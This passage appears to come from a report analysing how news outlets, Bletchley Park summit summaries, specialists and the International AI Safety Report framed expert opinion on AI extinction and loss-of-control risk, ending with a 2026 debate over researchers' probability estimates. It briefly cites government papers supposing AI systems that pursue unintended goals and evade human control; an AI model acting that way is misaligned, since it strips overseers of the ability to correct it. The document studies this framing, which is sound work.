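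Two news reports on Sunak's speech opened in nearly opposite ways. In the second paragraph of GB News's *Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'*, Cooke (2023) wrote that humanity could lose control of AI in "extreme cases". She gave the full quotation, which included "most unlikely", only later. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* began by reporting that the risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over.

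Cooke and Computer Weekly both quoted Sunak's speech at length, and both left out something that would have weakened their openings. Cooke included the line about losing sleep but not the one about experts who think the danger will never arise. Computer Weekly included those experts but cut the extinction statement, which Sunak had placed between the sentence on losing control and the reassurance. Its opening also dropped the words "right now", which matter because a danger twenty years away may be a good reason for a government to start work even if nobody needs to lose sleep over it yet.

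Heale (2023) suggested in the Spectator article *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* that "Dr Doom" was an apt nickname for Sunak at points in the speech. The nickname fits the passage on superintelligence, but Sunak opened by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" and spent much of the rest of the speech on medicine, productivity and start-ups.

### The summit chairs' version

The AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park six days after the speech. Its first day consisted of roundtables, and the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' summaries, dated 1 November. The UK published the summaries as host, not as government policy. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the session on loss of control.

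The summary of Teo's session repeats GO-Science's sentence about insufficient evidence almost word for word, but not the next sentence, in which the annex says that many experts consider the threat highly unlikely. The summary refers instead to "an active discussion among AI researchers", which doesn't indicate which way opinion leans. It partly makes up for this in the preceding sentence, which says that current models do not present an existential risk and that it is unclear whether anybody could ever develop systems that substantially evade human control.

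The summary gives no reason for the change. One guess is that participants disagreed about what most experts think, and "active discussion" was easier for everyone to accept. Whatever the reason, someone who read only the summary would probably picture a more evenly divided field than someone who read the annex would.

The summary's next point is that more substantive action may be suitable soon, such as greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, "or potentially even a pause". The same sentence about evidence appeared beside a refusal to rush into regulation in October and beside this possible pause in November, and it is compatible with both because it gives no probability.

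The summaries also use "existential threat" in a second sense. According to the roundtable on society, AI that people already know about poses an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality. A reader who searched for the phrase without reading the surrounding text could conclude that participants thought today's systems endangered human survival, which participants in the session on loss of control expressly denied.

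### What specialists made of the UK papers

More than 20 specialists commented on the speech and the papers in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, a collection of quotations for journalists. The page is undated, but some contributors call the speech "today's", so they were writing on 26 October. Many of the specialists do not specify whether they mean the speech, DSIT's main paper or one of the annexes, which accounts for part of their disagreement.

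Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the company Aligned AI, said the government had made "the bold claim" that frontier AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. He cited a page of DSIT's main paper. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, said the speech and the report showed that thinking was "shifting from the existential risks of AI to more real risks", such as misuse and misinformation.

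Armstrong and Ramchurn could both find support in the UK government's main paper. Armstrong was right that it describes how AI systems with unintended goals might reduce human control, but he left out that DSIT presented this as the concern of some experts, which others dispute. His company works on this problem, as he made clear, so he had a commercial reason to notice that part of the paper. Ramchurn was right that the paper has much more on misinformation, jobs and misuse than on extinction, but he didn't mention its statement that many experts consider a permanent and catastrophic loss of control a real possibility.

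Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham and Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath disagreed about what governments should do while experts are uncertain. Wheeler wrote that the risks in the report were "not over-hyped" and that safeguards must be in place well before anyone is nearly certain that superintelligence is close. She argued that it is too risky for officials to wait for evidence of harm, especially with open-source systems, since nobody can add controls to them after release.

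Tayyar Madabushi thought it premature to regulate on the basis of perceived existential threats, particularly when researchers disagree so much. He also had a technical reason. Language models sometimes appear to acquire abilities that nobody trained them to have, which has fed the fear that dangerous ones could emerge without warning. His team found, in research that DSIT cited, that a combination of memory, linguistic skill and learning from examples in the prompt could account for the apparently untrained abilities. He concluded that such models could be deployed without concern about hidden dangerous abilities.

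Wheeler saw uncertainty as a reason to prepare, while Tayyar Madabushi saw it as a reason to hold back. Knowing how many experts are worried would not settle the matter, because the two disagree about who has to prove their case first, but it might bring their views closer. To illustrate the disagreement among researchers, Tayyar Madabushi cited the sceptic Yann LeCun and other scientists at Meta but named nobody on the other side. Wheeler did not mention that many experts thought the gravest risk very unlikely. A figure for each group would have made both omissions more obvious.

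Some critics objected to discussing human extinction at all. Mike Cook of King's College London, commenting on the speech, wrote that "emotive claims" about it only distract people from the present risks of AI. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had read the papers, was relieved to find more on known, near-term risks than he had expected. The two had much the same priorities, and their verdicts seem to differ mainly because they were responding to different texts.

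Rashik Parmar, head of BCS, a professional body for computing, pointed out that over 1,300 technologists and leaders had signed its letter calling AI a force for good rather than an existential threat. No other commentator came as close to citing a count of opinion. But because people chose whether to sign, the number of signatures cannot show what share of researchers agree with the letter. The same is true of the extinction statement that DSIT and Sunak quoted.

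Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London thought that the papers summarised the literature well and that extinction through superintelligence was far less likely than disruption to jobs. She declared that she had been consulted for the GO-Science paper. Most commentators had not replied to the Science Media Centre's request for declarations of interest, so readers cannot tell how many others had contributed to the work they were commenting on.

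Computer Weekly introduced its article on Sunak's speech with the view of experts that there was "still too big a focus" on speculative catastrophes. Two of those experts, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge and Ben Brooks of the company Stability AI, had spoken at a panel on 25 October, before Sunak gave the speech. Brooks argued that the emphasis on frontier risks ignores more immediate, everyday ones, and Neff said that the summit would not address who gains economic power from AI. Both were criticizing the government's agenda, and their comments can't be evidence of how anyone received the speech.

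The law firm Wiggin noted that the main paper records disagreement among experts in several places, and concluded that its key message was the need for further research. The Institute for Government, a think tank, highlighted DSIT's claim that "the overarching risk is a loss of trust" in the technology. DSIT was worried that people would reject AI and miss its benefits, which is almost the reverse of the fear that they will hand over too much control.

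### The International AI Safety Report

Assessments of the International AI Safety Report are harder to interpret, because the people who praised it were often involved in it. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reported that the chief scientist of CSIRO, the country's national science agency, had called the May 2024 interim edition "brave and insightful". CSIRO had a seat on the panel that advised Bengio, so this praise may be sincere, but it is not an outside review.

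Sayash Kapoor contributed to the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Ali reports in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that Kapoor sees the report's value in showing a global consensus on AI safety risks among experts with "wildly different opinions". Kapoor also found it helpful that the report lays out where the experts disagree, because those questions often need more work.

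Kapoor's approval is informative because he and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy. He also told Ali that there had been a "drastic shift" from evidence-based safety to arguments based on speculation and existential risk. Bengio, the report's chair, has publicly warned of catastrophe. A report that both men could support is an achievement. Describing the disagreement in words probably made that easier, because Kapoor would have had reason to object to a printed probability. It also means their shared support shows very little about how large either man thinks the risk is.

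Ali calls the 2025 edition a "U.K. government report". The UK Government published it, but its writers decided the content. Readers who mistake it for a statement of the government's views may treat its description of expert opinion as a British policy position, as City AM did with Annex A.

The UK Government's publicity for the interim edition made it sound more conclusive than the chair, Bengio, did. The press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, said the research "shows the impact AI could have" if governments and societies fail to deepen their cooperation. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio used nearly the same words but wrote that the report "studies" this impact. "Shows" suggests a finding, so a reader of the press release might expect the report to have established what will happen.

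Ali also quotes a speech by US Vice President J.D. Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the full report was presented. Vance said that restricting AI's development now would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse a very promising technology. Kapoor thought Vance was partly pushing back against the idea that safety requires shutting AI down. The quoted passage responds to the wider debate and does not mention the report, so it is not evidence that Vance found the report alarmist.

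All these comments predate the 2026 edition, so they cannot show whether readers noticed its new wording on loss of control. Praise from contributors also cannot show whether outsiders found the earlier editions alarmist, balanced or too cautious.

### The argument of September 2026

Estimates of extinction risk reached a much larger audience in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views on X. He accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

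Axios compares this with the estimates of other well-known people. Geoffrey Hinton has given 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk as much as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much milder than extinction. Axios takes its numbers from individuals and cites neither an official report nor a survey of researchers, though one article can't show what others in the debate cited. The article also includes a warning from Paul Christiano, who had been on the outside panel that reviewed DSIT's main paper in 2023, but it doesn't mention that paper.

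A survey would have shown readers how typical Hubinger's estimate is. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 41% of those who answered the question about the next 100 years gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction and only the next decade. Anyone who gives 10% for that must give at least 10% for the survey's broader question, so if respondents were consistent, no more than 41% would have agreed with him, and probably far fewer. Readers who saw only the figures in Axios could easily have taken 10% to 25% as the normal range among experts.

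The article also suggests that numbers can be as ambiguous as words. According to Axios, a 10% estimate inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most people compare it with the risks they would accept from a plane or a medicine. Readers disagreed about what Hubinger was trying to tell them, even though he gave an explicit probability under his own name. Some took his post as a blunder and others as marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned share sale.
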